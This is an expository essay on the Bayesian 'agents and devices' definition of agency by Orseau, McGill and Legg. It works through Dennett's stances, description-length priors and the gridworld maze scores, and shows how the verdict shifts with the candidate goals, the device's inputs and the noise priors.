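# Agent or device: a Bayesian definition of agency and its dependence on the reference machine

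## Goals and mechanisms as two explanations of one behaviour

People explain behaviour by citing a goal (the cat sits by the door because it wants to go out) or a mechanism or rule (the door swings shut because a spring pulls it). Philosophers have long argued over which systems should be explained in terms of goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed to decide individual cases by calculation.

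At each time step the system receives an input and returns an output, and the observer sees only the record of these. The observer can describe the system as a *device*, using a rule that gives its next output (or the probability of each possible output) from its past inputs and outputs, or as an *agent*, using a goal that the system pursues optimally apart from occasional random errors. Almost any system fits both descriptions if they are allowed to be complicated enough. The calculation is meant to determine, from the record alone, whether "it wants X" explains the behaviour better than "it follows rule R". It gives the answer as a probability that the system is an agent.

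### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Three informal cases show what "better" means here. The first is a stone thrown through the air, which follows a parabola. "It wants to reach the ground" explains where the path ends but not its shape, since plenty of other paths also end on the ground. One could add the parabola to the goal, but Newton's laws explain the same path more simply, so the stone is a device.

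The opposite case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network maps a board position to a move, and it plays well even without the full program's search through future moves. It is purely reactive, so a rule describes it perfectly. But that rule consists mostly of the network's weights, a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. Orseau and colleagues therefore count the network as a system that lends itself strongly to description as an agent. However, "it wants to win" predicts a move only after somebody has worked out which moves are best, which in Go takes an enormous amount of computation. The network also plays imperfectly, so some of its moves would have to count as errors.

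A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and, in most rooms, predict the same actions. Its behaviour there gives little evidence for one explanation over the other. The predictions differ when the radiators are slow and go on warming the room after the boiler stops. A system that pursued the goal optimally would then switch the boiler off early to avoid the overshoot that the rule produces. Regular overshooting therefore makes a thermostat look a little more like a device.

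Whether thermostats are agents is an old dispute. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe one camp that counts even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents and another that says they only behave *as if* they were. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, because circumstances may prevent a system from using its capacities and because systems that behave the same way can differ greatly inside. The 2018 definition is designed to ignore a system's internal workings. It can classify a network that never looks ahead as an agent, so it does not test whether a system plans.

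### Dennett's stances

The examples of the stone and the thermostat, and the idea behind the definition, come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considered how to predict a chess computer's next move. One can take the *physical stance* and use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the energy of the input through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it a "pointless and herculean labor". One can take the *design stance*, following the program and assuming that every part works as designed. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, working out the best move given the goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expecting the machine to make it. People switch freely between the stances, so a player takes the intentional stance while a repairman takes the physical stance.

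Orseau and colleagues present the device as the formal counterpart of the physical stance and the agent as that of the intentional stance, and they set the design stance aside in a footnote. One can object that their devices belong closer to the design stance. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" mentions no metal strip or current and holds for thermostats of any construction, much as one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The objection seems right about the physical stance, but devices fit the design stance only loosely too. Dennett held that every prediction from the design stance relies on the notion of function, on what a part is *for*, and a device in the 2018 sense has no functions. A broken thermostat is just a device with a different rule. Classifying a system as a device therefore means that some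 rule from inputs to outputs explains the record well, not that anyone has explained the system by its physics.

A harder problem is that the intentional stance is so easy to take. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gave the example of a lectern in a lecture hall, described as a perfectly rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett disqualified the lectern because the beliefs and desires add no predictive power, since everyone already knew what it would do and chose them to fit.

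McGregor and colleagues showed how general the lectern problem is. Their framework pairs a goal with the environment the system supposedly believes it is in, and they proved that every system behaves optimally for some such pair, possibly a trivial one. For any deterministic system, there is a pair for which only its behaviour is optimal. They conclude that explanations by mechanism and by goal are two kinds of description of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that one can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents in the way the 2018 paper attempts.

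If some goal can always be found to fit a behaviour, finding one tells us nothing about the system. The comparison must instead rest on how well a goal explains the behaviour, and the measure of that may depend on the observer. Robert Nozick put a version of this problem to Dennett. If Martians could predict everything people do from the motions of their particles, would people have no beliefs from the Martian point of view? Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could foresee each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order without noticing that countless other movements would have placed the same order. On this view, observers are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Orseau and colleagues give up part of that objectivity. They subtitle their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency* and call their probability subjective.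 *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. How much this relativity matters depends on how much the answer varies between observers, which can be quantified.

### The tools of the comparison

A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each possible history. For example, "Below 20 degrees, heat; otherwise stay off" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1.

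A *reward function* is the formal version of a goal. It assigns each moment a number between 0 and 1, depending on what has happened so far. For example, it could assign 1 to every minute in which the room is within half a degree of 20, and 0 to every other minute.

An *optimal action* is one that gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In a room at 15 degrees, the optimal action is to heat, even though there is no reward in the next minute either way. If each minute of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward ten minutes away still counts for about 35% of its full value.

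*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for actions that earn it. If a commuter takes the longer street every morning and stops at the bakery there, a reward for bread explains the detour, but a reward for arriving early does not. The method assumes there is a goal, so it would find one even for the falling stone. Orseau and colleagues adapt the method to compute how probable the observed actions are if some goal produced them, and compare that with how probable they are if a rule did.

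The *description length* of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. A one-line loop prints it, and the number 10,000 inside that loop takes about 13 bits. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost always needs a program of about 10,000 bits.

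In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tied the intentional stance to description length. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits, and Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that. Two people may find different patterns in the same picture. Jones has a simple pattern with many exceptions, Brown has a complicated one with few, and Dennett thought there might be no ground for calling either of them wrong. Their descriptions can still be compared by total length, which is the length of the pattern plus the length of a list of its exceptions. With an error rate *p*, the list takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is about 730 bits if Jones is wrong on 25 per cent of the dots and about 258 if Brown is wrong on 5 per cent. Brown's total is therefore shorter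 if Brown's pattern takes less than about 470 bits more to state than Jones's. A simple goal pursued with errors can be compared with an elaborate rule in the same way.

As one general way to turn description lengths into probabilities, Orseau and colleagues propose giving a hypothesis of ℓ bits a *prior weight* (its weight before any data come in) of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit hypothesis starts with weight 1/1,024 and a 13-bit one with an eighth of that. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, so they can serve as probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat this inequality as the basic link between codes and probabilities.

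The observer measures all these lengths in a programming language called the *reference machine*, which must be universal, meaning that one can write in it an interpreter for any other language. Suppose one such language has a built-in instruction for keeping a quantity near a value, so that the thermostat's goal takes 20 bits and its rule 24. The goal then starts with 16 times the weight of the rule. In a language with a built-in threshold switch, the two lengths could be reversed, and the rule would start with 16 times the weight of the goal, although the thermostat behaves the same way. The effect is limited, because the lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant (the invariance theorem), but that constant depends on the languages.

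Dennett touched on this in a footnote, where he asked why we can't simply name one of the pictures "F" and transmit that single letter. He answered that a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names will be as long as the pictures. So the pictures can't all have short names, but an observer can still give a short name to one favourite.

Orseau and colleagues use *Bayes' rule* to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, given the record of its behaviour. For each of the two classes, agents and devices, they form a *mixture*, the average of the predictions of all hypotheses in the class, weighted by their priors. They give the two classes equal prior probability. If the agent mixture gave the observed outputs a probability of 1/8 and the device mixture 1/32, the probability that the system is an agent is 1/8 divided by the sum of 1/8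 and 1/32, which is 0.8.

The *margin* is often easier to work with. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent mixture's probability to the device mixture's, so a positive margin favours the agent. Here the ratio is 4, so the margin is 2 bits. The 2018 paper uses natural logarithms, which give the margin in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a margin of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

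### Goals for their own sake and goals as means

A woman walks to a bus stop, rides to a pharmacy and buys aspirin for a headache. She wants to reach the bus stop only because the bus goes to the pharmacy, and she wants the aspirin only because it stops the pain. Both are *instrumental goals*, which she pursues only because they lead to something else. Relieving the pain is a *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake. Dennett's test is to keep asking "Why?" The answers usually end at survival, food, comfort or the absence of pain, which nobody needs a further motive to want.

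An observer with only a record of behaviour cannot always tell a terminal goal from a step towards one. In the formalism, whatever the reward function rewards is terminal by definition, and the steps towards it follow from acting optimally. Suppose a woman in pain walks to a bus stop on her way to a pharmacy. If the record stops when she reaches the bus stop, it fits a reward for standing at bus stops just as well as a reward for relief from pain. If the buses had been on strike, she would have headed for the pharmacy some other way, and her behaviour would have distinguished the two rewards. When the record contains no such day, the prior weights determine which reward is chosen and how many terminal goals she is counted as having.

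Every real record is finite, and an observer must choose a language and a set of priors to score it. Would an observer with a different reference machine or different priors reach the same verdict from the same record?

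## How the agent score and the device score are computed

An observer's choices affect the verdict through the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture each assign to the recorded outputs. Orseau and colleagues define both probabilities in general terms, then compute them for a system simple enough for a reader to check much of the arithmetic by hand.

### A triangle among four balloons

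The system is a yellow triangle in a maze on a square grid. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. The maze also contains four stationary balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter, not a program, chooses the triangle's sequence of moves. The calculation then compares two explanations of the path: the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons, or it reacts to whatever is in front of it.

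A device's input is the kind of cell it faces in the direction of its last move, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. Its rule may also use the last move. Six kinds of cell times four last moves makes 24 *contexts*. A deterministic rule assigns one move to each context, so there are 4^24 such rules, or about 280 trillion. One of them follows walls by continuing in the same direction unless there is a wall ahead, and in that case turning left.

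An agent in the same maze knows the map and its own position. The device receives neither.

### The device score

If rule *d* has prior weight *w*(*d*), then

device mixture = Σ *w*(*d*) × *d*(outputs given inputs),

where the sum runs over all rules and the weights add up to 1. The probability that a rule gives to a whole record is the product of the probabilities it gives to the single outputs, each worked out from what came before.

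In the experiments the class is wider than the 280 trillion deterministic rules. It contains every rule that assigns each context its own probabilities for the four moves, and the prior treats all such sets of four probabilities as equally likely. There are infinitely many of them, so the sum becomes an integral, but the integral has an exact solution. Suppose the system met a context *n* times and made the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times there. That context contributes the factor

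3! × *n*₁! × *n*₂! × *n*₃! × *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

and the device mixture is the product of these factors over all contexts. A context that the system never met contributes a factor of 1.

The formula is equivalent to predicting the moves one at a time, giving each move probability (*r* + 1)/(*v* + 4), where *v* is the number of earlier visits to the context and *r* is how often the system made that move on those visits. On the first visit, every move has probability 1/4. If the system went right, "right" has probability 2/5 on the second visit, and if it keeps going right, 3/6 on the third and 4/7 on the fourth. The mixture's predictions quickly adjust to a consistent reaction, but they start again at 1/4 for every move in each new context.

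Orseau and colleagues report the *negative log-likelihood* of each record, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gives it. Lower scores are better. If the triangle repeats a tight loop of four moves in open space for 25 steps, it meets one context seven times and three others six times each. It always reacts the same way to a given context, and the score is 18.08 nats. The circling trajectory in the paper, also 25 steps long, has a device score of 18.01. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have produced a score of 34.66.

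The paper prints the full counts for a triangle that makes 99 random moves across eight contexts. For example, after a downward move with an empty cell ahead, the triangle went up twice, down twice, left three times and right eight times. Putting the full counts into the factorial formula gives 141.64 nats, which matches the printed score.

### The agent score

The agent score takes more work to compute, because a goal predicts actions only once the best way to pursue it is known. The first step is therefore to solve a planning problem for each goal. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of what can follow, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In the maze, reaching the balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Each further step from the balloon multiplies the value of a position by γ, so the optimal actions are those that begin a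 shortest route. If two shortest routes start in different directions, both first steps are optimal.

Unlike the maze example, the general definition also covers an agent that is unsure what its environment is like. Such an agent considers several models of the environment and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The second step allows for mistakes. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes an optimal action, choosing evenly among ties, and with probability ε it takes one of the other actions, again choosing evenly. Suppose *m* of the *T* recorded moves were optimal for some goal. For a known ε, that goal gives the record the probability

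(1 − ε)^*m* × ε^(*T* − *m*) × *S*.

Here *S* accounts for choosing with equal probability among the optimal actions, or among the other actions when a mistake is made. If *k* of the four actions are optimal at a step, an optimal move contributes a factor of 1/*k* and a mistake contributes a factor of 1/(4 − *k*).

The observer does not know ε, so the third step averages over it, treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *S* does not depend on ε, and the rest is a standard integral:

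∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^*m* ε^(*T* − *m*) dε = *m*! (*T* − *m*)! / (*T* + 1)! = 1 / ((*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *m*)),

where *C*(*T*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* steps out of *T*. A single goal therefore gives the record the probability

*S* / ((*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *m*)),

which is equation 3 of the paper.

An observer who knows nothing about the error rate ε should find every number of optimal moves, from 0 to *T*, equally likely, so each has probability 1/(*T* + 1). Given that number, every arrangement of the mistakes is equally likely, which is why the denominator also includes *C*(*T*, *m*). A faultless run has only one possible arrangement, so the only penalty for not knowing ε is the factor 1/(*T* + 1), or 3.3 nats over 25 steps.

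How probability is divided among tied actions matters just as much. If a goal makes two moves equally good, each gets half the probability, so every two-way tie lowers the log-probability of the observed moves by exactly one bit. A vague goal leaves many moves tied, so it predicts little even though it is rarely wrong.

The last step averages over the four balloons with weight 1/4 each, so specifying which balloon is the triangle's goal takes at most two bits.

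In an example that uses both scores, the triangle moves right five times along an open corridor. It had also moved right just before. The red balloon is ahead of it, and the other three are behind.

- The device mixture sees one context and the same reaction five times. It gives the record a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56, or about 0.018.
- The goal "red" has five optimal moves out of five and no ties, so its probability is 1/6. For each of the other goals all five moves were mistakes, each one of three possible mistakes, so the probability is 1/6 × 1/243. The average over the four goals is about 0.042.

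With a prior of 1/2 for each class, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.042/(0.042 + 0.018), or 0.70, and the margin is 1.2 bits in favor of the agent class. After 20 moves in a longer corridor, the margin would be 4.4 bits, even though "keep going right" is about as simple as a rule can be. The agent class scores higher because it has only one unknown error rate to learn, whereas the device class has three free probabilities in each context.

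### Five trajectories

The table gives the printed scores for five trajectories in nats and the margins that follow from them. Positive margins favour the agent.

| Trajectory | Device score | Agent score | Margin in nats | Margin in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 | −28.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +6.85 | +9.9 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | +11.49 | +16.6 |
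| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 | −36.7 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 | −3.6 |

The paper also gives the negative logarithm of each posterior probability. When the margin is large, this value for the less probable class should nearly equal the difference between the two scores, but for two trajectories it does not. The paper gives 19.40 for circling, where the scores differ by 19.47, and 17.24 for the wall-following triangle, where they differ by 25.46. The margins in the table come from the scores. The verdicts are the same either way, since even 17.24 nats means odds of about 30 million to one.

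The straight run shows how the terms of the agent score add up. A route of 19 moves with no errors and ten two-way ties would add ln 4 for the choice of balloon, ln 20 for the unknown error rate and 10 × ln 2 for the ties, giving the printed score of 11.31 nats. A route of 39 moves with no errors and nine ties would give the same total. The device score is also fairly good, because much of a direct route continues in the same direction.

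The slow route is stronger evidence of agency than the straight one. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. If every mistake was a step back, it made 15 of them, since each mistake and its reversal add two steps. Uncertainty about the error rate and where the mistakes would occur then accounts for 37 of the 72 nats in the agent score. The rest comes from the choice of balloon, the choice among wrong moves and the ties. That is a poor score for a goal, but the device mixture, whose only input is the next cell, does even worse on such a winding path, and a long record allows a large difference between the two scores. Orseau and colleagues explain the verdict by the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which they say makes up for the detours.

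The margin shows only which class predicts the moves better, and both can predict them poorly. Guessing the 99 random moves at 1/4 each would give a log loss of 137.24 nats. The device mixture's loss is 4.4 nats higher than that, and the agent mixture's is 6.9 higher. The probability of 0.92 that the random triangle is a device means only that the device mixture assigned less probability to patterns absent from the moves. The best-fitting ε for the agents is about 0.6, as expected for moves made without regard to any balloon, because a random move misses a single optimal action three-quarters of the time and both of two tied optimal actions half the time.

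In a further trajectory the triangle changes its target midway, which calls for an agent mixture that allows changes of goal.

### Small classes in place of all programs

None of these scores involves a reference machine. The four balloons have equal weights, the device probabilities have a uniform prior, and nobody measures the length of a program. The experiments test whether the Bayesian comparison gives sensible answers once someone has chosen the two classes, but they don't test the proposal to choose those classes by description length.

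In that proposal the device class is *universal*, meaning that it contains every computable rule with a positive weight. With the weights of 2^(−ℓ), the result is a variant of the mixture that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as a general method of prediction. Since the mixture is a sum, it is at least as large as any one of its terms:

device mixture ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × (probability given by any one rule of ℓ bits).

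If a 500-bit rule describes the system, the mixture therefore does at most 500 bits worse than that rule, however long the record grows. The same construction works for goals, with every computable reward function in the class. Orseau and colleagues describe the result as an inversion of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that acts optimally across all computable environments. The inversion infers which rewards would explain a system's actions, whereas AIXI finds the best actions for a given reward.

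Nobody can compute either mixture exactly. In the maze, by contrast, planning takes moments, and the remaining computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of steps. The paper mentions a variant that penalizes devices for running time and penalizes goals twice for their length, but its experiments do not use it.

### Who chooses the goals?

The weakest part of the demonstration is its use of the four balloons as the only goals. They are the most noticeable things in the maze, and whoever designed the maze also chose the goals. A triangle can hardly do well as an agent unless it heads for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but they answer that a simple reaction explains the behaviour without any intention. However, their agent class does not contain the goal of avoiding walls, so the score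 of 45.55 reflects only the balloon goals. The experiment never compared the goal of avoiding walls with the simple reaction as an explanation.

Practical work on inferring goals has the same difficulty. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), most methods still start from a fixed list of candidate goals and update their probabilities. Some newer methods don't use a fixed list. One proposes goals based on common subgoals, then reweights them by how well they explain the observed actions. Another has a language model score goals stated in ordinary words. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses cases where the set of possible goals is very large or infinite. All this work assumes that the person or robot has a goal, so it could supply better candidates for the agent mixture but not an alternative explanation to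 compare with it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a neural network that can represent a great many utility functions. Instead of taking a weighted average, it searches for the function that best predicts the behaviour, with no penalty for complexity. The paper notes that, given enough freedom, some utility function fits any deterministic behaviour perfectly by rewarding exactly the actions taken. It addresses this by defining utility over things other than the actions, such as the positions reached, but a person still has to choose which things to include. A prior that favours short reward functions would give less weight to such tailor-made goals without requiring that choice, but the maze experiments don't use one.

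### A goal that every action serves

If the class contains all reward functions, it might seem that one of the shortest would win every time. A reward that is always 1 makes every action optimal, because the triangle earns the maximum whatever it does. Since no behaviour could count against this goal, the constant reward might seem to predict every record as well as possible, which would make everything an agent with no particular goal.

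Equation 3 shows that this does not follow. Under the constant reward, all four actions tie at every step, so each has probability 1/4, and any record of *T* moves has probability 4^(−*T*)/(*T* + 1). No record can rule out the constant reward, but it predicts only uniformly random moves. On the slow route, its negative log probability would be 95.70 nats, compared with 72.04 for the balloons and 83.53 for the devices. On the circling trajectory, it would be 37.92 nats, about the same as for the balloons and more than twice the figure for the devices.

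Rewards that are constant except in one cell are no more of a problem as a group. If that cell is worth less than the rest, the goal predicts little beyond the agent avoiding it. If it is worth more, the goal may predict a great deal, and the balloon goals are of this kind.

Part of the objection still holds for random behaviour, however. The factor 1/(*T* + 1) is a penalty for not knowing how often the agent errs, so it is out of place for the constant reward, under which every action is optimal and the agent cannot err. In the formula, ε still removes probability from the four actions, and because there is no wrong action to receive it, the probabilities add up to less than 1. If one adds the constant reward to the four balloons and gives all five goals equal weight, the printed formula yields an agent score of 143.11 nats on the 99 random moves, and the device stays ahead by about 2 bits.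 Without the superfluous factor, the agent score is 138.85 nats and the agent leads by 4 bits, so the triangle that moves at random would count as an agent with a goal that every action serves equally well.

This happens because uniform probabilities are only one point in the device mixture's continuum of rules, and the mixture loses 4.4 nats while learning that the contexts make no difference. Giving the rule "move at random" its own weight in the device class would remove most of the advantage.

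Later measures are designed to place random behaviour on the non-agent side. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare a policy's probability under two procedures: drawing a random reward and optimising for it, and drawing the policy itself at random. They identify the second procedure with a reward of zero everywhere, so a constant reward is the baseline. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than uniform guessing does, and they prove that the measure is zero for any utility that the system's actions cannot affect.

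*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this answer is incomplete. In a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so pursuing the goal looks the same as wandering aimlessly. The measure gives zero, but no behaviour in that maze could score higher, so the zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is a fair point about what the mouse wants, but it matters less for comparing explanations, because a goal that makes no difference to behaviour does not help explain it.

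### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A mediocre chess player is plainly trying to win, but the definition can represent this only by treating the player as an optimal one who sometimes slips and then picks any of the inferior moves with equal probability. If a position has 30 legal moves, one of them best, and the player misses the best move half the time, each of the other 29 moves gets a probability of 1.7 per cent. A natural second choice is then as likely as a move that gives away the queen for nothing, although real players choose the natural move far more often.

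Real players also don't err at a constant rate. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied millions of decisions in chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these positions, so we know exactly which moves are blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. How often people blunder depends most on the share of legal moves that are blunders. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when that share was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more than weaker ones.

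A rough calculation shows how much less accurately a single ε predicts blunders than a rate that varies with the position. The curve that Anderson and colleagues fitted to amateur games implies a blunder rate of about 3 per cent in positions where three in ten of the available moves are blunders, and 37.5 per cent where nine in ten are. Suppose half the positions in a record are of each kind. The best single rate is then about 20 per cent. Using it instead of two separate rates loses about 0.16 bits per move, or 16 bits over a hundred moves, which is as much as the whole margin for the slow route to the blue balloon.

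This also happens in tasks simpler than chess, such as grid mazes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through mazes to a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and the walls denser. In one version, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. Over 97 per cent of the model's moves were still optimal, but 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. In equation 3, such mistakes count as random noise.

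A bad model of mistakes makes an imperfect agent's record less probable under the agent mixture. This raises the agent score in nats but doesn't change the device score, so it biases the comparison against imperfect agents. A weak chess player need not come out as a device, though, because the rules that predict weak players well are very long. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network trained to imitate players of a given rating. Maia-3 does not search ahead, so it is a device under the 2018 definition, and it predicts 57.1 per cent of the moves in a large set of online games. Even if each of its 79 million parameters took only one bit, and it encoded each move in two fewer bits than "wants to win, with errors", it would need about 40 million moves to make up for its length. The short goal would therefore keep its advantage on the record of one player's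 career, even with a bad model of mistakes.

Some papers use better error models. MacDermott and colleagues make an action more probable the more utility it brings, so mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that such a formula accounts for how good an action is but not how hard it is to find. They assume that people search for a good action until a limited budget runs out, and they infer the budget along with the goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) similarly assumes that agents plan part of the way, act, and plan again.

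In the mazes of Jacob and colleagues, the budget model predicted 44 per cent of moves, against 20 per cent for the formula based on utility alone. They had generated those moves with agents that searched to a limited depth, so the test favoured their model. On human chess games it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 for a rival model that also searches and 42.1 for a network that only imitates. The cruder model had a practical advantage for Orseau and colleagues, because it gave them an exact formula for the average over all error rates. To get that formula, they changed the usual definition of ε, under which a random action may happen to be the optimal one.

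## How the verdict changes with the list of goals, the device's inputs and the noise priors

The maze scores depend on three choices that another observer could question: the four balloons are the only goals, the device's only inputs are the next cell and the last move, and the priors on noise are uniform. Because the classes are so small, anyone can change one of these choices and recalculate the verdict.

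The *break-even shift* is the number of bits by which the priors must change to bring the margin to zero. The straight run to the magenta balloon has a margin of 6.85 nats, so its break-even shift is 9.9 bits, a factor of about 940. An observer who thought devices were 940 times as common as agents would be undecided after watching the run. An observer who started with even odds between the classes would also be undecided if they divided the weight of the goal "magenta" by 940.

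I. J. Good made this kind of calculation in 1950, according to *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021). His example was extrasensory perception. If someone correctly guesses three random digits in a row, the evidence favours extrasensory perception by 1,000 to 1, and anyone who gave it prior odds below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. After twenty correct digits, rejecting it would require prior odds below 1 in 10^20. The straight run is about as strong evidence for an agent as three correct digits are for extrasensory perception. The break-even shift gives the size of the disagreement that would overturn a verdict, and one can then check whether ordinary disagreements are that large. Some statisticians object that working backwards from the conclusion lets people pick whichever prior gives the answer they want, but the break-even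 shift doesn't pick a prior.

### Adding goals to the list

Each of the four balloons has weight 1/4. On a list of *N* equally weighted goals, "magenta" has weight 1/*N*, and if the added goals predict the run badly, the agent mixture shrinks in proportion. The two classes tie when

*N* = 4 × e^6.85 ≈ 3,800.

With a longer list, the observer would classify the triangle as a device, although its moves are exactly the same. The observer would still be almost certain that the triangle's goal, if it has one, is the magenta balloon, but would think it less likely that the triangle has a goal at all. On the same assumption, the observer would attribute the slow route to the blue balloon, which has a margin of 11.49 nats, to an agent until the list reached about 390,000 goals.

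Twelve cells are enough to produce more than 3,800 goals if a goal can be "reach any cell in this set", because they form 4,095 non-empty sets. But if the magenta balloon is in one of those cells, about half of the sets contain it, and many of the corresponding goals predict the same run. So the number of goals matters less than how the weight is spread among them. The tie comes when about 1/3,800 of the total weight is on goals that predict the run as well as "magenta" does.

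Extra goals can also turn a device into an agent. A triangle that circles a two-by-two block of cells for 25 steps scores 18.08 nats under the device mixture. Suppose the list gains two goals for every such block in a 20-by-20 maze, one for circling it clockwise and one for anticlockwise, with a reward for each step to the next cell of the loop. This adds at most 722 goals, for a total of 726 with the balloons. Under the goal that matches the triangle's block and direction, all 25 moves are optimal and none are tied, so the agent score is ln 726 + ln 26 = 9.85 nats. The circling triangle is now an agent by 11.9 bits. The longer list reduces the straight run's margin by ln(726/4) = 5.20 nats, leaving it an agent by 2.4 bits.

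Circling a block may be a silly goal, but equal weights make it as probable as every other goal on the list, and leaving it off the list gives it a prior of zero.

### Changing what the device observes

Suppose the device also has a compass that shows which moves begin a shortest route to a given balloon. It can then follow a very short rule, "Go where the compass points." If the device errs as often as an agent does and also chooses evenly among tied moves, each move is as likely under this rule as under the goal of reaching that balloon.

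If the device class puts half its weight on four such rules, one for each balloon, and the other half on the original rules, its score on the straight run improves from 18.16 to 12.00 nats, which is the agent score plus ln 2. The margin falls from 9.9 bits to 1 bit. It cannot exceed 1 bit on a record of any length, because the new device mixture always gives the moves at least half the probability that the agent mixture gives them.

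This looks like cheating, because the agent explanation requires planning the shortest route through the maze, while the device receives the result of that planning as an input. The objection is much weaker in an open field, where a simple sensor could detect the balloon's direction and moving towards it is a plausible reaction. A fairer compass for the maze would show the straight-line direction to the balloon and ignore the walls. It would mislead the device wherever the only route starts by leading away from the balloon, so a triangle that took such detours would still look like an agent.

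More information doesn't always improve the device's predictions. If its only input were its own position, every cell on a shortest route would be a new context, and the mixture would give each move a probability of 1/4. If the straight run took 19 moves, as its agent score suggests, the device score would be 19 × ln 4 = 26.34 nats and the margin 21.7 bits. The margin for the same moves is therefore 1, 9.9 or 21.7 bits, depending on what the observer assumes the triangle can perceive. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The experimenter decides what the device observes in a gridworld, but an observer studying an animal has to guess what it perceives.

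### Noise priors that favour one side

Priors on noise can change the verdict just as much. In a constructed run of 24 steps, every action is optimal for one balloon, and two actions are tied at ten of the steps. Each of four contexts occurs six times, and the device always makes the same move in a given context.

With uniform priors, each context contributes a factor of 3! × 6!/9! = 1/84, so the device score is 4 × ln 84 = 17.72 nats. The agent score is the sum of ln 4 for the choice of balloon, ln 25 for the unknown error rate and 10 × ln 2 for the ties, or 11.54 nats if the other balloons contribute nothing. The triangle is an agent with probability 99.8 per cent.

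A uniform prior treats a device that picks its moves almost at random as no less likely than one with firm habits. An observer who expects devices to have firm habits might prefer a *Dirichlet(1/4) prior*, which acts as if the observer had already seen each of the four moves a quarter of a time in every context. After *v* visits, *r* of which led to a given move, the probability of that move is (*r* + 1/4)/(*v* + 1) instead of (*r* + 1)/(*v* + 4). The six identical moves in a context now have the probability

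1/4 × 1.25/2 × 2.25/3 × 3.25/4 × 4.25/5 × 5.25/6 = 0.0708.

The mixture assigns the second move a probability of 62.5 per cent, up from 40 per cent under the uniform prior. The device score falls to −4 × ln 0.0708 = 10.59 nats. If the agent's prior is unchanged, the probability that the triangle is a device is 72 per cent.

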